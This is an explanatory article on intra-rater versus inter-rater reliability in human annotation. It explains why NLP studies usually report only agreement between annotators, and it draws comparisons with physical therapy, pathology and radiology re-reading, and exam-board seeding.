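# Intra-rater and inter-rater reliability in human annotation, and why NLP studies often report only the second

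## What intra-rater and inter-rater reliability measure

Intra-rater reliability is the consistency of one person's judgements when that person judges the same things again. Inter-rater reliability is the agreement among different people who judge the same things. Both matter wherever human judgements are used as measurements, such as when doctors read scans, teachers mark essays, or researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, pay people to label texts for training and testing their systems. Anyone who assigns such a label or score is a rater, though NLP researchers usually write "annotator".

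Suppose two annotators mark each of four comments as offensive or not, then do so again two weeks later without seeing their first answers. The comments, in order, are "You're being ridiculous", "Oh, that's just perfect", "Whatever you say, boss" and "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard". Both the comments and their labels come from an invented example in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), which treats annotation as a kind of measurement.

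| | First round | Second round, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | offensive, offensive, offensive, not | offensive, not, offensive, not |
| Annotator 2 | not, not, not, offensive | not, offensive, not, not |

Reading down a column compares two people's labels from the same round, which shows inter-rater reliability. The annotators agree on none of the four comments in the first round and only on the last comment in the second. Reading along a row compares one person's labels across the two rounds, which shows intra-rater reliability. Annotator 1 repeats three of the four labels and Annotator 2 repeats two.

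Chew and colleagues wrote these comments to be hard to label, so the figures are worse than a real study would give, though the gap may be smaller than one would hope. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 American crowdworkers label 50 comments as offensive or not, then label them again after two weeks. On average, two different workers gave a comment the same label 68.3% of the time, while a worker repeated their own first label 74.4% of the time. The researchers had picked comments that split an earlier set of annotators, so an ordinary sample would probably score higher on both measures. Still, workers changed their own answers on about one comment in four.

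### Reliability, agreement and validity

Agreement is how closely two sets of ratings match. *The COSMIN study reached international consensus on taxonomy, terminology, and definitions* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) defines reliability as the share of the total variance in the measurements that comes from "true" differences among the patients. The definition came from an effort to settle the vocabulary of health research, in which a group of specialists called COSMIN polled experts over several rounds. In annotation, the comments take the place of the patients.

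The panel had first accepted a simpler wording, under which a reliable measurement gives the same results each time it is administered. The organisers then noticed that this did not fit the statistics the panel preferred, which indicate how well a measurement tells patients apart, so the definition refers to variance. In annotation, for example, if every comment in a batch is harmless and two annotators label every one "not offensive", they agree completely, but their agreement doesn't show whether they could recognise an offensive comment.

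A reliability figure depends on the items being rated as well as on the raters. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017), a handbook chapter on linguistic annotation, gives the example of two people estimating the weights of some elephants and some mice. Within each species, their estimates might agree no better than chance, but when the animals are pooled, agreement is near perfect because both people know that elephants are heavier than mice.

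Validity is whether the ratings capture what they are supposed to capture. In the COSMIN definition, "true" means the average score over infinitely many repetitions, which may not be the correct score. A rater can therefore be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. In another of Chew and colleagues' illustrations, two annotators check factual claims, including the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The annotator who lacks medical knowledge marks it false in both rounds, so the ratings are consistent, as intra-rater reliability requires, but wrong.

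Adding raters does not remove the problem. Artstein and Poesio point out in their 2008 survey article, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, that two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be mistaken. If annotators are inconsistent, some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the material, but consistency does not prove that the labels are right.

### Why raw agreement needs a correction for chance

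Two annotators who label comments at random will agree on half of them, on average, if there are two equally likely labels, and on a third if there are three. Equally careless annotators will therefore have lower agreement when there are more labels to choose from.

Skewed label distributions distort observed agreement far more. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to the other. Two annotators who assign labels at random in those proportions would both choose the common label for 90.25% of items and both choose the rare one for 0.25%. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% looks high but is slightly worse than chance. Artstein gives a more extreme example, a search for passages that rename a gene, in which about 200 of more than 19,000 words qualify. Two annotators could each mark 200 words, with none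 in common, and still agree on 98% of the text.

Chance-corrected measures address this by subtracting the agreement that random labelling would produce from the observed agreement, then dividing the difference by its maximum possible value. Perfect agreement then scores 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0. The best-known of these measures, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, differ in how they estimate chance agreement. The same correction applies when one annotator labels the same items twice. An annotator who labels 95% of comments "not offensive" could match their own first round on 90.5% of them by luck, so a high raw figure for self-consistency can also be misleading.

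### Three reasons why ratings differ

Some raters are harsher than others overall, which is called general severity. A rater may also have stable views of particular items that others don't share. For example, one person may object to sarcasm but not swearing, while another does the opposite. Finally, the same person judges the same item differently on different occasions because of tiredness, distraction, mood or what they have just read, which is called occasion noise.

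The term "occasion noise" comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein on variability in professional judgement. They call the other two kinds level noise and pattern noise. *How noisy is your company*, a review of the book in strategy+business, illustrates occasion noise with a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony said that about a quarter of a performance rating relates to performance, and the rest is level noise, occasion noise and pattern noise, which here is the rater's personal response to the individual.

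Simple addition shows what each comparison in the grid picks up. On a numerical scale, and simplifying the model in Chew and colleagues, a rating is a sum:

rating = the item's shared value + the rater's severity + the rater's settled view of that item + occasion noise

Take a comment with a shared value of 5 on a ten-point scale of offensiveness. Rater A is severe (+1), particularly dislikes this sort of remark (+1) and is having an average day (0), so A gives it 7. Rater B is lenient (−1), has no special view of it (0) and is irritable this morning (+1), so B gives it 5. The gap of 2 between them is a severity gap of 2 plus a gap in settled views of 1, less a noise gap of 1. All three sources are in there, partly cancelling, and nobody can recover them from the number 2. Now A returns after two weeks in a better mood (−1) and gives the comment 6. A's severity and A's view of the comment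 are the same as before, so both drop out of the subtraction, and the whole difference of 1 is occasion noise. That is why a repeat round, a second rating of the same items by the same raters, isolates it. (With labels such as "offensive" the sum sits on a hidden scale, and the label depends on where the total falls, but the logic holds.)

The subtraction assumes that A has not changed their mind between the two ratings, since a real change of view would look like noise. It also assumes that A has forgotten the first rating. A rater who remembers it can repeat it, which hides the noise in their judgement.

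Without a repeat round, a rater's settled views are hard to separate from occasion noise, even with many items. One round is enough to estimate severity because it affects all of a rater's labels, but a single odd label could reflect either a settled view or a slip. In the grid above, Annotator 2 marks the fourth comment offensive and then, two weeks later, not offensive. Only the second label shows that the first was a slip.

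Even a repeat round cannot always show why annotators disagree. In an example from Chew and colleagues, Annotator 1 labels both "You're being ridiculous" and "Whatever you say, boss" offensive twice, and Annotator 2 labels both not offensive twice. Chew and colleagues intend the first comment to show a difference in standards. For the second, both annotators consider sarcasm offensive, but Annotator 2 fails to notice it each time. The labels are the same in both cases, so to distinguish them the annotator has to look again and say whether they stand by the label.

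Kahneman and Sibony use the word "noise" only for unwanted variation, as when two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses. The word fits Annotator 2's blind spot but is a poor fit for a considered disagreement over what counts as an insult. NLP researchers increasingly use the term "label variation", which covers error, ambiguity and real differences of view, so they don't have to decide in advance which of these explains a disagreement.

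Another cause is ambiguity in the item itself. Both annotators change their labels for "Oh, that's just perfect" between rounds, in opposite directions, because without context the remark could be praise or sarcasm. Ambiguity makes all annotators less consistent, so some of the variation counted as occasion noise in a repeat round comes from the text.

Chew and colleagues looked for these effects in a real dataset. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same four reviewed all the labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. The researchers counted any departure from the consensus label as an error and estimated how much the chance of error varied, as a standard deviation on the log-odds scale. It was 0.74 across items, 0.30 across annotators and 0.22 across rounds. Ambiguous items had about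 nine times the odds of an error, but the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves, which explains some of that link. The figure for rounds is a rough guide to occasion noise at best, because annotators reviewed existing reasons in the second round instead of labelling afresh. Also, a single term per round captures a shift shared by all annotators but misses individual changes in opposite directions.

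### The same ideas under different names

Each field that relies on raters has its own words for the row and the column.

| Field | One rater, two occasions | Different raters | Ratings against the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health measurement | intra-rater reliability | inter-rater reliability | validity |
| Content analysis | stability | reproducibility, replicability | accuracy |
| NLP | intra-annotator agreement, stability, consistency | inter-annotator agreement, often just "reliability" | correctness, accuracy |
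| Research on judgement | occasion noise | system noise | bias |

The term in the last row refers to variation, while the terms in the other rows refer to a lack of it. System noise is the unwanted variation among people who ought to be interchangeable. It includes occasion noise as well as level and pattern noise.

Some of these words change scope from one row to the next, which can easily mislead a reader who moves between fields. In health research, "reliability" covers both kinds. Abercrombie and colleagues use it only for agreement between annotators. They use "stability" for labels that hold over time and "consistency" for the annotator who produces them. Artstein equates a reliable annotation process with a reproducible one.

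"Reproducibility" has more than one meaning. In content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media, it means agreement between people. The 2010 COSMIN panel considered it as the umbrella term for inter-rater, intra-rater and test-retest reliability. In one round, 55% preferred it and 32% preferred "reliability", but the organisers kept "reliability" and the panel later accepted it.

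In health research, "test-retest" has a narrower meaning than elsewhere and usually refers to patients filling in the same questionnaire twice. In NLP, "agreement" can mean almost any kind of consistency between ratings, but *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies* (Mokkink, Boers and colleagues, 2020) uses it for measurement error when the outcome is a category. That is the absolute amount of mismatch, as distinct from reliability. The safest way to interpret a published figure is to check who rated what, and when.

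### Krippendorff's ranking

The terms in the content analysis row come from Klaus Krippendorff, whose textbook on the subject shaped how NLP researchers think about agreement. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a text developed from that book for users of a coding program, he defines stability as a coder's ability to code the same documents again with the same result. Replicability, his other word for reproducibility, is the ability of different coders, working independently from the same instructions, to arrive at the same data. Accuracy is correspondence with a trusted standard. He ranks stability as the weakest evidence, replicability as stronger and accuracy as the strongest. But trusted standards are rare, and where one exists there is little point in coding the material again, so he recommends measuring replicability. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding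 Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) had earlier called reproducibility "arguably" the strongest of the three and the most feasible to test.

He ranks replicability above stability because, as the addition above shows, disagreement between coders already includes each coder's own instability, so a team that passes the harder test has also passed the easier one. This reasoning holds for a team that passes, but when agreement between coders is low, the researcher cannot tell whether the coders hold different views or would each label the same items differently a week later. The ranking doesn't help the researcher decide whether to keep the variation, as in the first case, or to rewrite the instructions or collect more ratings, as in the second.

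NLP took its practice from this tradition. Artstein and Poesio trace the field's standard measure to a 1996 proposal by Jean Carletta, who borrowed it from content analysis. Guides have continued to focus on agreement between annotators, up to James (2026), whose *Counting on Consensus* is about choosing an inter-annotator measure. Artstein also gives a practical reason for using different people, which is that one person might remember their earlier labels.

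NLP studies often report only inter-rater reliability because the field learned to treat reliability as whether other people can reproduce the labels, which appears to make a repeat round with the same annotators unnecessary. Inter-rater reliability is also easier to measure. It can be calculated as soon as two people have labelled the same texts, whereas a repeat round requires bringing the same people back after long enough for them to forget their first labels.

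## Deciding which kind a study needs: the practice in diagnosis and physical therapy

Clinical researchers also find it a nuisance to bring a rater back for a second round, but many do it because the kind of reliability a study needs depends on how the measurement will be used. A physical therapist who treats one patient over six months needs to know their own intra-rater reliability, because a change in the patient's score may not be real if it is smaller than the usual variation in the therapist's scoring. A hospital where any of six radiologists might read a scan needs to know their inter-rater reliability, because the patient should get the same diagnosis whoever is on duty. The hospital also depends on intra-rater reliability, since radiologists who contradict themselves will also contradict each other.

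The COSMIN Risk of Bias tool, a checklist for judging reliability studies, includes this rule. Before grading a study, Mokkink and colleagues want the reader to work out exactly what question its design can answer, since even a sound study may not answer the reader's question. This includes identifying which source of variation the researchers varied, such as the rater, the occasion or the equipment, and whether they repeated the whole measurement or only part of it, such as the reading of an image.

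### How much change one therapist can detect

Physical therapists convert consistency into a practical figure, the minimal detectable change. It is the smallest difference between two scores that measurement error alone would rarely produce. The calculation starts from the standard error of measurement, the typical error in a single score. A difference between two scores contains two errors, which makes its typical error √2 times as large, and 95% of differences due to error alone fall within 1.96 times that amount:

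minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

*Validity and reliability of the Balance Error Score System (BESS) Thai version* reports balance scores for 51 people with chronic neck pain. The score is a count of errors and averages about 19. A physical therapist scored a video of each patient twice, seven days apart, and the researchers also compared that therapist's scores with another rater's. The standard error was 1.11 points for the same therapist and 1.83 points for two raters. By the formula above, the smallest detectable change is about 3.1 points with the same therapist and about 5.1 with two raters. The published thresholds are higher, at 4.34 and 7.16, apparently because the researchers multiplied by 2 instead of √2. With either set of thresholds, a drop of five errors is a detectable improvement if the same therapist scores both tests, but not if a different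 one scores the second.

This design does not capture variation in the patient's performance, though, because the therapist scored the same video twice. Patients have good and bad days, so a therapist who tests someone in March and again in June needs a larger threshold than the video gives. Likewise, rating a recorded psychotherapy session twice isolates the rater's occasion noise but does not show how much the patient or the therapist varies from session to session.

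*Reliability and Validity of a New Transfer Assessment Form for Stroke Patients* comes closer to the therapist's situation. Four assessors scored the patients to measure agreement between raters, and two of them repeated the assessment after two weeks. The researchers calculated the minimal detectable change from the repeat scores because the form has to detect change in a single patient.

### Studies that measured both

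One of the simplest studies to measure both kinds of reliability used a test of how far the ankle bends. The person lunges towards a wall with the heel on the floor, and the rater measures either the distance from the big toe to the wall or the angle of the shin. In *Intra-rater and inter-rater reliability of a weight-bearing lunge measure*, Bennell and colleagues (1998) had four raters with varying clinical experience test 13 healthy people in random order. Two of the raters measured everyone again a week later.

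The researchers reported intraclass correlations (ICCs), which give the share of variance that comes from real differences among the people measured, so 1 is perfect. The ICC between raters was 0.97 for the angle and 0.99 for the distance, and the two raters who repeated the test had ICCs of 0.97 to 0.98 with their own earlier scores. On these figures, it hardly matters whether one therapist or several follow a patient. But the conditions were favourable. Each score was the average of three trials, which cancels some of the noise, and the sample was small and included no injured ankles.

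Professional judgements are harder to make consistent than measurements of distance. In *Psychometric evaluation of the Decision Support Tool for Functional Independence*, 60 health professionals used a tool for assessing older people who live at home. The ICC among the 23 physical therapists was only 0.49. Twelve physical therapists also repeated their assessments, and their agreement with themselves averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. Most of them evidently used the tool consistently, but not in the same way as their colleagues. A patient therefore gets fairly consistent assessments only by staying with one therapist.

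*Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study from February 2026, found a similar pattern among 79 hospital pharmacists in Germany, who rated the clinical, economic and organisational relevance of pharmacists' interventions. Krippendorff's alpha between raters was below 0.67 on all three dimensions, which the researchers classed as poor. Pharmacists with at least ten years' experience agreed with each other less than the whole group did. After 14 days, 61 of the 79 rated the material again, and agreement with their own earlier ratings was above 0.60 on every dimension and 0.74 on the clinical one.

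The comparison is rough, because the researchers used alpha between pharmacists and an ICC within them, and the two measures are not on quite the same scale. But if the pattern is real, the remedy is for the pharmacists to agree on what counts as relevant, since more ratings from the same people would mainly reproduce each one's own standard. A repeat round can also lose raters. In this study, nearly a quarter did not come back, even though the gap was only two weeks.

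### When raters agree with colleagues as well as with themselves

People often agree with themselves more than with others, as one would expect. *Reliability of the test of gross motor development*, a review of studies of a movement test for children, found somewhat higher consistency within raters than between them. The Modified Ashworth Scale is an exception. It is the most common clinical scale for spasticity, muscle tightness that can follow a stroke or brain injury. The therapist moves the patient's joint through its range by hand and rates the resistance.

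*Inter- and intra-rater reliability of the Modified Ashworth Scale* (Meseguer-Henarejos, Sánchez-Meca and colleagues, 2018) pooled 33 studies with 1,065 participants. The meta-analysis combined ICCs and similar coefficients separately from Cohen's kappas. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Different raters | Same rater, two occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Legs, ICC | 0.69 (0.56–0.78) | 0.64 (0.54–0.73) |
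| Legs, kappa | 0.36 (0.24–0.47) | 0.49 (0.37–0.59) |
| Arms, ICC | 0.78 (0.68–0.85) | 0.75 (0.67–0.81) |
| Arms, kappa | 0.63 (0.35–0.80) | 0.59 (0.47–0.70) |

In the table, intra-rater reliability is higher than inter-rater reliability only for kappa in the legs. The intervals overlap in every row, so the table doesn't show that therapists agree with themselves less than with others, but it also gives no sign that they agree with themselves more, as expected. Some of the 33 studies measured only one kind of reliability, so the two columns partly describe different patients and therapists. But *Muscle Excitability Scale for the assessment of spastic reflexes* (2024) measured both kinds in the same people with spinal cord injuries and found much the same thing. Weighted kappa was 0.69 between raters and 0.72 within them for the Modified Ashworth Scale, and 0.52 and 0.50 for a newer scale.

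The likeliest reason is that the patient changes. Researchers often compare two raters on the same day but bring a single rater back on another day. One study protocol, *Reliability and validity of an adapted hip abductor strength measure*, even has this in its definitions: different testers on the same occasion, or the same tester on different occasions. The sum in the first section, with its terms for severity, settled views and occasion noise, then needs another term for the patient's condition on the day. Two therapists who see the patient on one day share that term, so it drops out when their scores are subtracted. It does not drop out when one therapist sees the patient on two days. If the therapists are equally noisy, and each word below stands for the variance from that source, the variance of the difference between two scores is:

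two therapists, same day: 2 × (severity + settled views + noise)

one therapist, two days: 2 × (patient's daily variation + noise)

Suppose severity and settled views each contribute 1 to the variance of a score, noise contributes 2, and the patient's daily variation contributes 4. The difference between two therapists' scores then has a variance of 8, and the difference between one therapist's scores on different days has a variance of 12. The single therapist looks less consistent than the pair, but the extra variance comes from the patient. This happens whenever patients vary more from day to day than therapists vary in severity and settled views.

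Other tests provide evidence for this explanation. *A Scoping Review of Minimal Important Change and Minimal Detectable Change* reports that, for a scale of leg function after stroke, some studies of a single rater gave a larger detectable change than a study of different raters. The single-rater studies had left longer between tests, and the reviewers concluded that the passing of time may have added more error than the change of rater. In *A weightbearing technique for the measurement of ankle joint dorsiflexion*, raters measured the ankle lunge with a straight knee on two occasions a week apart. With a digital inclinometer, the ICC was 0.95 between raters, but 0.88 for the experienced raters against their own earlier measurements and 0.77 for an inexperienced one. For the inexperienced rater, 95% of the differences between the two occasions lay between −9.1 and 8.3 degrees, compared with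 ±5.7 degrees for different raters. *Back foot influence on dorsiflexion* (De Ste Croix, 2020) cites ranges for lunge tests of 0.65 to 0.99 for raters' agreement with themselves and 0.80 to 0.99 for agreement between raters.

The explanation remains unproven for the Ashworth scale. Meseguer-Henarejos and colleagues checked whether the number of days between different raters' tests affected their agreement. They found no clear effect in the legs and a borderline one in the arms, where longer gaps went with higher agreement. They did not run the same check on repeat tests by one rater. Having more raters did lower agreement. They suggest that many studies had no standard protocol for the patient's position, the number of repetitions or the time of day, so each extra therapist brought another way of doing the test.

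A better design can separate variation in the patient from variation in the rater. In *The Intra- and Inter-Rater Reliability of an Instrumented Spasticity Assessment*, two raters in turn stretched the muscles of children with cerebral palsy while the sensors stayed in place. The researchers compared the two raters, and also compared the first rater's repeated stretches within that session. They then took the sensors off, gave the child a two-hour break, and had the first rater put the sensors back on and repeat the test. A drop in consistency after the break would have to come from the child, the sensor placement or the rater's state, since the rater's general habits were the same throughout.

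In other tests the therapist's own habits matter more. The Modified Tardieu Scale requires the therapist to stretch a spastic muscle at a fast speed, and researchers found that this speed varied about twice as much between therapists as within one therapist.

### Reading the same slide twice

A biopsy slide or an X-ray film does not change between readings, so a second reading by the same person tests only the reader's consistency. Text does not change either, so diagnostic re-reading is the closest clinical parallel to a repeat round of annotation.

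Radiologists noticed early, in mass chest X-ray surveys, that readings were inconsistent. By October 1947, American public health specialists had found that few readers agreed with themselves or with others when a series of films was read twice. They attributed this to the "personal equation", and one proposal was to have at least two people read every survey film independently. Garland (1949) summarised part of a larger investigation of the problem in *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures*, and wrote that even experts show "enormous variations in their ability to be consistent with themselves and others".

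Much larger studies have since measured this. In one, 49 pathologists from eight American states each read the same 60 breast biopsies, one glass slide per case, and read them again at least nine months later. The researchers compared each pathologist's two readings, and compared different pathologists' first readings with each other.

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, both readings | Different pathologists, first reading |
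|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 53% | 43% |
| Benign, without atypia | 84% | 77% |

These percentages are not corrected for chance. Pathologists agreed with themselves more than with each other in every category, but only by 3 to 10 percentage points. For atypia, they agreed with their own earlier reading 53% of the time and with a colleague's 43% of the time, so most of the inconsistency would remain even if a hospital gave all its biopsies to one pathologist. The low self-agreement suggests that these slides probably sit near a boundary that no individual can place reliably, rather than that pathologists hold rival views of what atypia is. The 43% figure alone could not have separated these explanations. The inconsistency matters because a woman's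 treatment or follow-up can depend on the diagnosis.

A repeat reading can also show which reader is inconsistent. In *Reproducibility of a protocol for standardized reading of chest X-rays* (2022), radiologists in Colombia read films of 278 children under five who lived with someone who had tuberculosis. Readers 1 and 2 gave the same reading for 90.0% of films (kappa 0.59). Reader 1 matched their own earlier readings for 95.5% (kappa 0.86), but Reader 2 did so for only 84.0% (kappa 0.51). Reader 2 thus agreed with Reader 1 more often than with themselves. Reader 2's inconsistency affects both readings when they are compared with themselves, but only one when they are compared with Reader 1, who adds little inconsistency. Comparison with a consistent reader can therefore make an inconsistent one look more reliable than they are. Agreement between the two would not have shown which of them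 needed more training.

The length of the interval between scorings affects how far such figures can be trusted. In June 2026, *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* described a worldwide course for 751 pathologists on scoring PD-L1, a protein on tumour cells that helps doctors decide whether to give immunotherapy. Pathologists scored 15 samples on one day and again the next. Across 4,441 pairs of scores, both scores were on the same side of the 1% cutoff 95.9% of the time (kappa 0.87) and of the 50% cutoff 91.4% of the time (kappa 0.83). This agreement looks far higher than for the breast biopsies, but the task was different, and with only 15 samples and one night in between, some pathologists may have remembered their answers. The course may also have changed how they scored, though not all in the same direction, since at the 50% cutoff 171 scores moved from negative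 to positive and 207 from positive to negative.

### What the standards ask about repeat readings

In *Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) were proposed* (2011), Kottner, Audigé and colleagues wrote that the reliability of scales among the people who use them was "widely unknown" and that reports often left out details of the sample, design and analysis. They proposed 15 reporting items, which the *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) sets out as a form. Under the first item, researchers should identify the kind of reliability or agreement they investigated in the title or abstract. They should also specify the population of raters they have in mind, which connects the study to its intended use.

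Several GRRAS items apply directly to repeat readings. Researchers should report how many repeat observations they planned and how many they made, and explain the sample size. They should also describe the interval between measurements, what clinical information the raters had, whether the raters were blind to anything, and whether the ratings were independent. Estimates should come with a measure of their uncertainty. Under GRRAS, studies should give enough detail for readers to tell which kind of reliability a figure represents, but they don't have to measure both kinds.

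COSMIN's tool grades the quality of the study itself, from "very good" to "inadequate". Its design standards cover whether the patients were stable between measurements, whether the interval was appropriate, whether conditions were otherwise alike, and whether the professionals took the measurements and assigned the scores without knowing the results of the other measurements. A study that does not state its interval gets "doubtful" on that standard. An earlier draft referred to professionals administering the repeated measurements "independently", but this was changed to the wording about knowledge of other results after comments from the panel. The new wording suits a repeat round because a rater can score without knowing their earlier scores, though not independently of themselves.

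*Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Validation of the Jebsen-Taylor Hand Function Test* explains that the interval between ratings should be short enough for patients to stay the same and long enough for memory to fade. The study used six days. Slides and films don't change, so only memory matters and pathologists can wait nine months. Annotation projects can wait as long, provided their raters' views stay the same.

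Hiding the first score may not be enough if the rater recognises the case. In *Development and psychometric evaluation of a physician global assessment*, rheumatologists re-scored 50 of their own lupus patients three months after the visit, using the clinical notes and the patients' own reports with the original score and the patient's name removed. The sample size was chosen to give a 90% chance of detecting an ICC of at least 0.4. The rheumatologists had met the patients before giving the first score but had only paperwork for the second, so some of the difference between the scores could come from that loss of information. COSMIN's standard on similar conditions is meant to catch this kind of problem.

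### How often researchers follow the practice

Few studies that use a clinical scale check its reliability with their own raters. Meseguer-Henarejos and colleagues found 636 studies that used the Modified Ashworth Scale, of which only 33 reported a reliability figure from their own data. The other 603 relied on earlier work, which is called reliability induction. The reviewers call this an error because a scale's reliability can change from one use to the next. Of the 33 studies, 15 reported both inter-rater and intra-rater reliability, 12 only inter-rater and 6 only intra-rater. Researchers still test the scale both ways, as Mikša Pušnik, Pirkmajer and Tomc Žargi (2026) did with 23 children with cerebral palsy in *Intra- and interrater reliability of the Modified Ashworth Scale*.

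Repeat sessions are more common in studies designed specifically to test reliability. In *How reliable are reliability studies of fracture classifications?*, Audigé, Bhandari and Kellam (2004) reviewed 44 studies of the systems surgeons use to sort broken bones into types. Thirty-two had two classification sessions and 12 had one. At most 32 therefore measured raters' consistency with themselves, since researchers can also use a second session to test the effect of training or a different kind of image. The reviewers searched for studies of agreement between observers, so they would have missed any that measured only self-consistency.

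The same review suggests that the rule about intended use is hard to follow. Researchers often did not make clear how they meant surgeons to use the classification, and the raters represented its eventual users in only 4 of the 44 studies. No study justified the number of fractures it included. Agreement was mostly modest. Of 86 kappas between observers at the first session, 4 were above 0.80 and 33 were below 0.40.

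The number of available readers often seems to determine which kind of reliability a study measures. In a June 2026 breast cancer study, *Early identification of neoadjuvant therapy non-response via multimodal immune-imaging biomarkers*, two radiologists read the MRI scans independently, and the researchers reported the agreement between them. A single senior pathologist scored the biopsies, then scored them again eight weeks later without seeing the first results. Both checks were reasonable with the staff available. But if other hospitals use the biopsy scores to guide treatment, their own pathologists will do the scoring, and one pathologist's consistency doesn't show whether others would give the same scores.

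## Checking the consistency of essay markers

Researchers who want repeat rounds in NLP have pointed to essay marking as a field where they are already routine. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, a study of language models that judge text, wrote that reporting intra-rater reliability is standard in essay grading, as it is in physical therapy and clinical diagnostics. For essay grading they cited a 2017 article by Yoav Cohen of Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation. (This is not the Cohen of Cohen's kappa.)

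*Estimating the Intra-Rater Reliability of Essay Raters* (Cohen, 2017) supports nearly the opposite claim. Cohen wrote that researchers mostly report intra-rater reliability in medicine and seldom do so in psychology or education, citing a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby that found it in only 7 of 75 studies, while most reported agreement between raters. Haldar and Hockenmaier's complaint that NLP studies leave out intra-rater reliability doesn't depend on the original claim, but essay marking is a poor example for NLP researchers to follow.

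Cohen gives two reasons why studies often leave out intra-rater reliability. A second reading costs money, and two readings of one essay by the same person are not truly independent, especially since an essay is easier to remember than a one-line comment.

### A re-marking experiment from the 1930s

Researchers have occasionally had examiners mark the same scripts twice. Sir Philip Hartog, who directed an international inquiry into examinations, gave 14 experienced examiners 15 school certificate scripts that had all received the same middling mark from the examining authority. The examiners gave them more than 40 different marks. When they marked the same scripts again 12 to 19 months later, they changed their verdict of fail, pass or credit in 92 of 210 cases. These figures come from *Chance of Pass*, a United Press Association cable sent from London in December 1935.

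Examiners repeated their own verdicts only 56% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three equally likely verdicts. The scripts were a hard test, because a middling mark may lie close to a boundary, where a small change in the mark changes the verdict. An ordinary pile, with some plainly good and plainly bad scripts, would probably have produced fewer reversals. *Chance and the Examiners*, a newspaper commentary on the cable, complained that the report did not make clear whether the same examiners had marked both times, but presumed that they had. That would fit the total of 210 verdicts, since 14 examiners each marked 15 scripts.

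In their 2005 review of marking reliability, Meadows and Billington called Hartog and Rhodes's 1936 book on the subject "seminal". They also noted that the public still assumed exam marks were highly reliable, despite contrary findings going back to a 1912 study by Starch and Elliott.

### What examination boards do instead

Examination boards could not easily repeat Hartog's experiment as a routine check. In 2025, students in England produced more than 17 million exam scripts, and examiners fulfilled around 73,000 contracts to mark them, according to Ofqual (2025), the exams regulator. Re-reading one script in a hundred would mean another 170,000 readings. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, a paper from Cambridge Assessment, reports that boards have struggled to find enough examiners to mark scripts once, "never mind twice".

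Most boards that mark on screen rely on "seeds", which are real answers that senior examiners have already marked. According to Ofqual's *Exam marking: how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018), senior examiners choose the seeds after the exam, agree a "definitive" mark for each and decide how far an examiner's mark may differ from it. The board then mixes the seeds into the examiners' work. At WJEC, a Welsh board, examiners mark eight seeds for each question and cannot see the senior examiner's mark, according to WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts*.

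Cambridge International's *Producing assessments* requires examiners to show, before live marking begins, that they apply the mark scheme in the same way as the principal examiner. During live marking, seeds test whether they still do. According to Tes, a magazine for teachers, an examiner who gives a seed an unacceptable mark cannot continue marking that question until someone has spoken to them. After too many failures, the board may take them off the question permanently and have their earlier marking redone.

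For longer essay answers, some boards send the same answer to two examiners and use the first examiner's mark if the two marks fall within the tolerance. Examiners who still mark on paper send samples to a more senior examiner, who can have them stopped from marking and their scripts reassigned, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, official guidance for England published in June 2026. At WJEC, team leaders review 25 scripts from the first third of each paper-marking examiner's work.

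All these checks compare an examiner with somebody else. In Krippendorff's terms from the first section, seeding measures accuracy, because the definitive mark is a trusted standard, and double marking measures replicability. Research for the boards has often followed the same pattern. In *A further report of investigations into the reliability of marking*, Murphy collected re-marking results in 20 subjects over four years, but senior examiners did the re-marking. The word "consistency" can also mislead. One measure in Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* is the probability that a student receives the definitive grade, which depends on agreement with senior examiners.

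This is a sensible choice for an examination board because students do not choose their examiner, so the board needs examiners to be interchangeable. An inconsistent examiner's marks will also differ from the definitive marks. But the seeds don't show why an examiner's marks differ. Suppose someone's marks on eight seeds differ from the definitive marks by +1, −1, +2, −2, 0, 0, +1 and −1. The differences average zero, so the examiner is neither harsh nor lenient overall. They could be occasion noise, or the examiner could consistently disagree with the definitive marks on those six answers. The board would have to send the examiner the same seeds again to find out.

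Boards come closest to checking self-consistency when they look for drift. Seeds arrive at random intervals throughout the marking period, and boards continuously analyse the results for signs that an examiner is becoming less accurate, as *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?* explains. Senior examiners at one English board, AQA, believed that marking got worse over the two to three weeks as the training meeting grew more distant and deadlines approached. Pinot de Moira set out to test this with A-level scripts in *Marking consistency over time*, and pointed out that the impression might be wrong because supervisors are busier towards the end and concentrate on the examiners who worry them most, so the marking they see then is worse than average. A seeding system that samples every examiner throughout avoids this bias, but it can still miss inconsistency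 that has no direction, as when an examiner is generous one day, harsh the next and then generous again.

### Estimating consistency without a second reading

Cohen's article offers a way to estimate each marker's self-consistency from a single round of marking. The method uses correlations, which equal 1 when two markers' scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when the scores are unrelated. A correlation ignores severity, so if one marker always gives two marks fewer than another, their scores still correlate perfectly.

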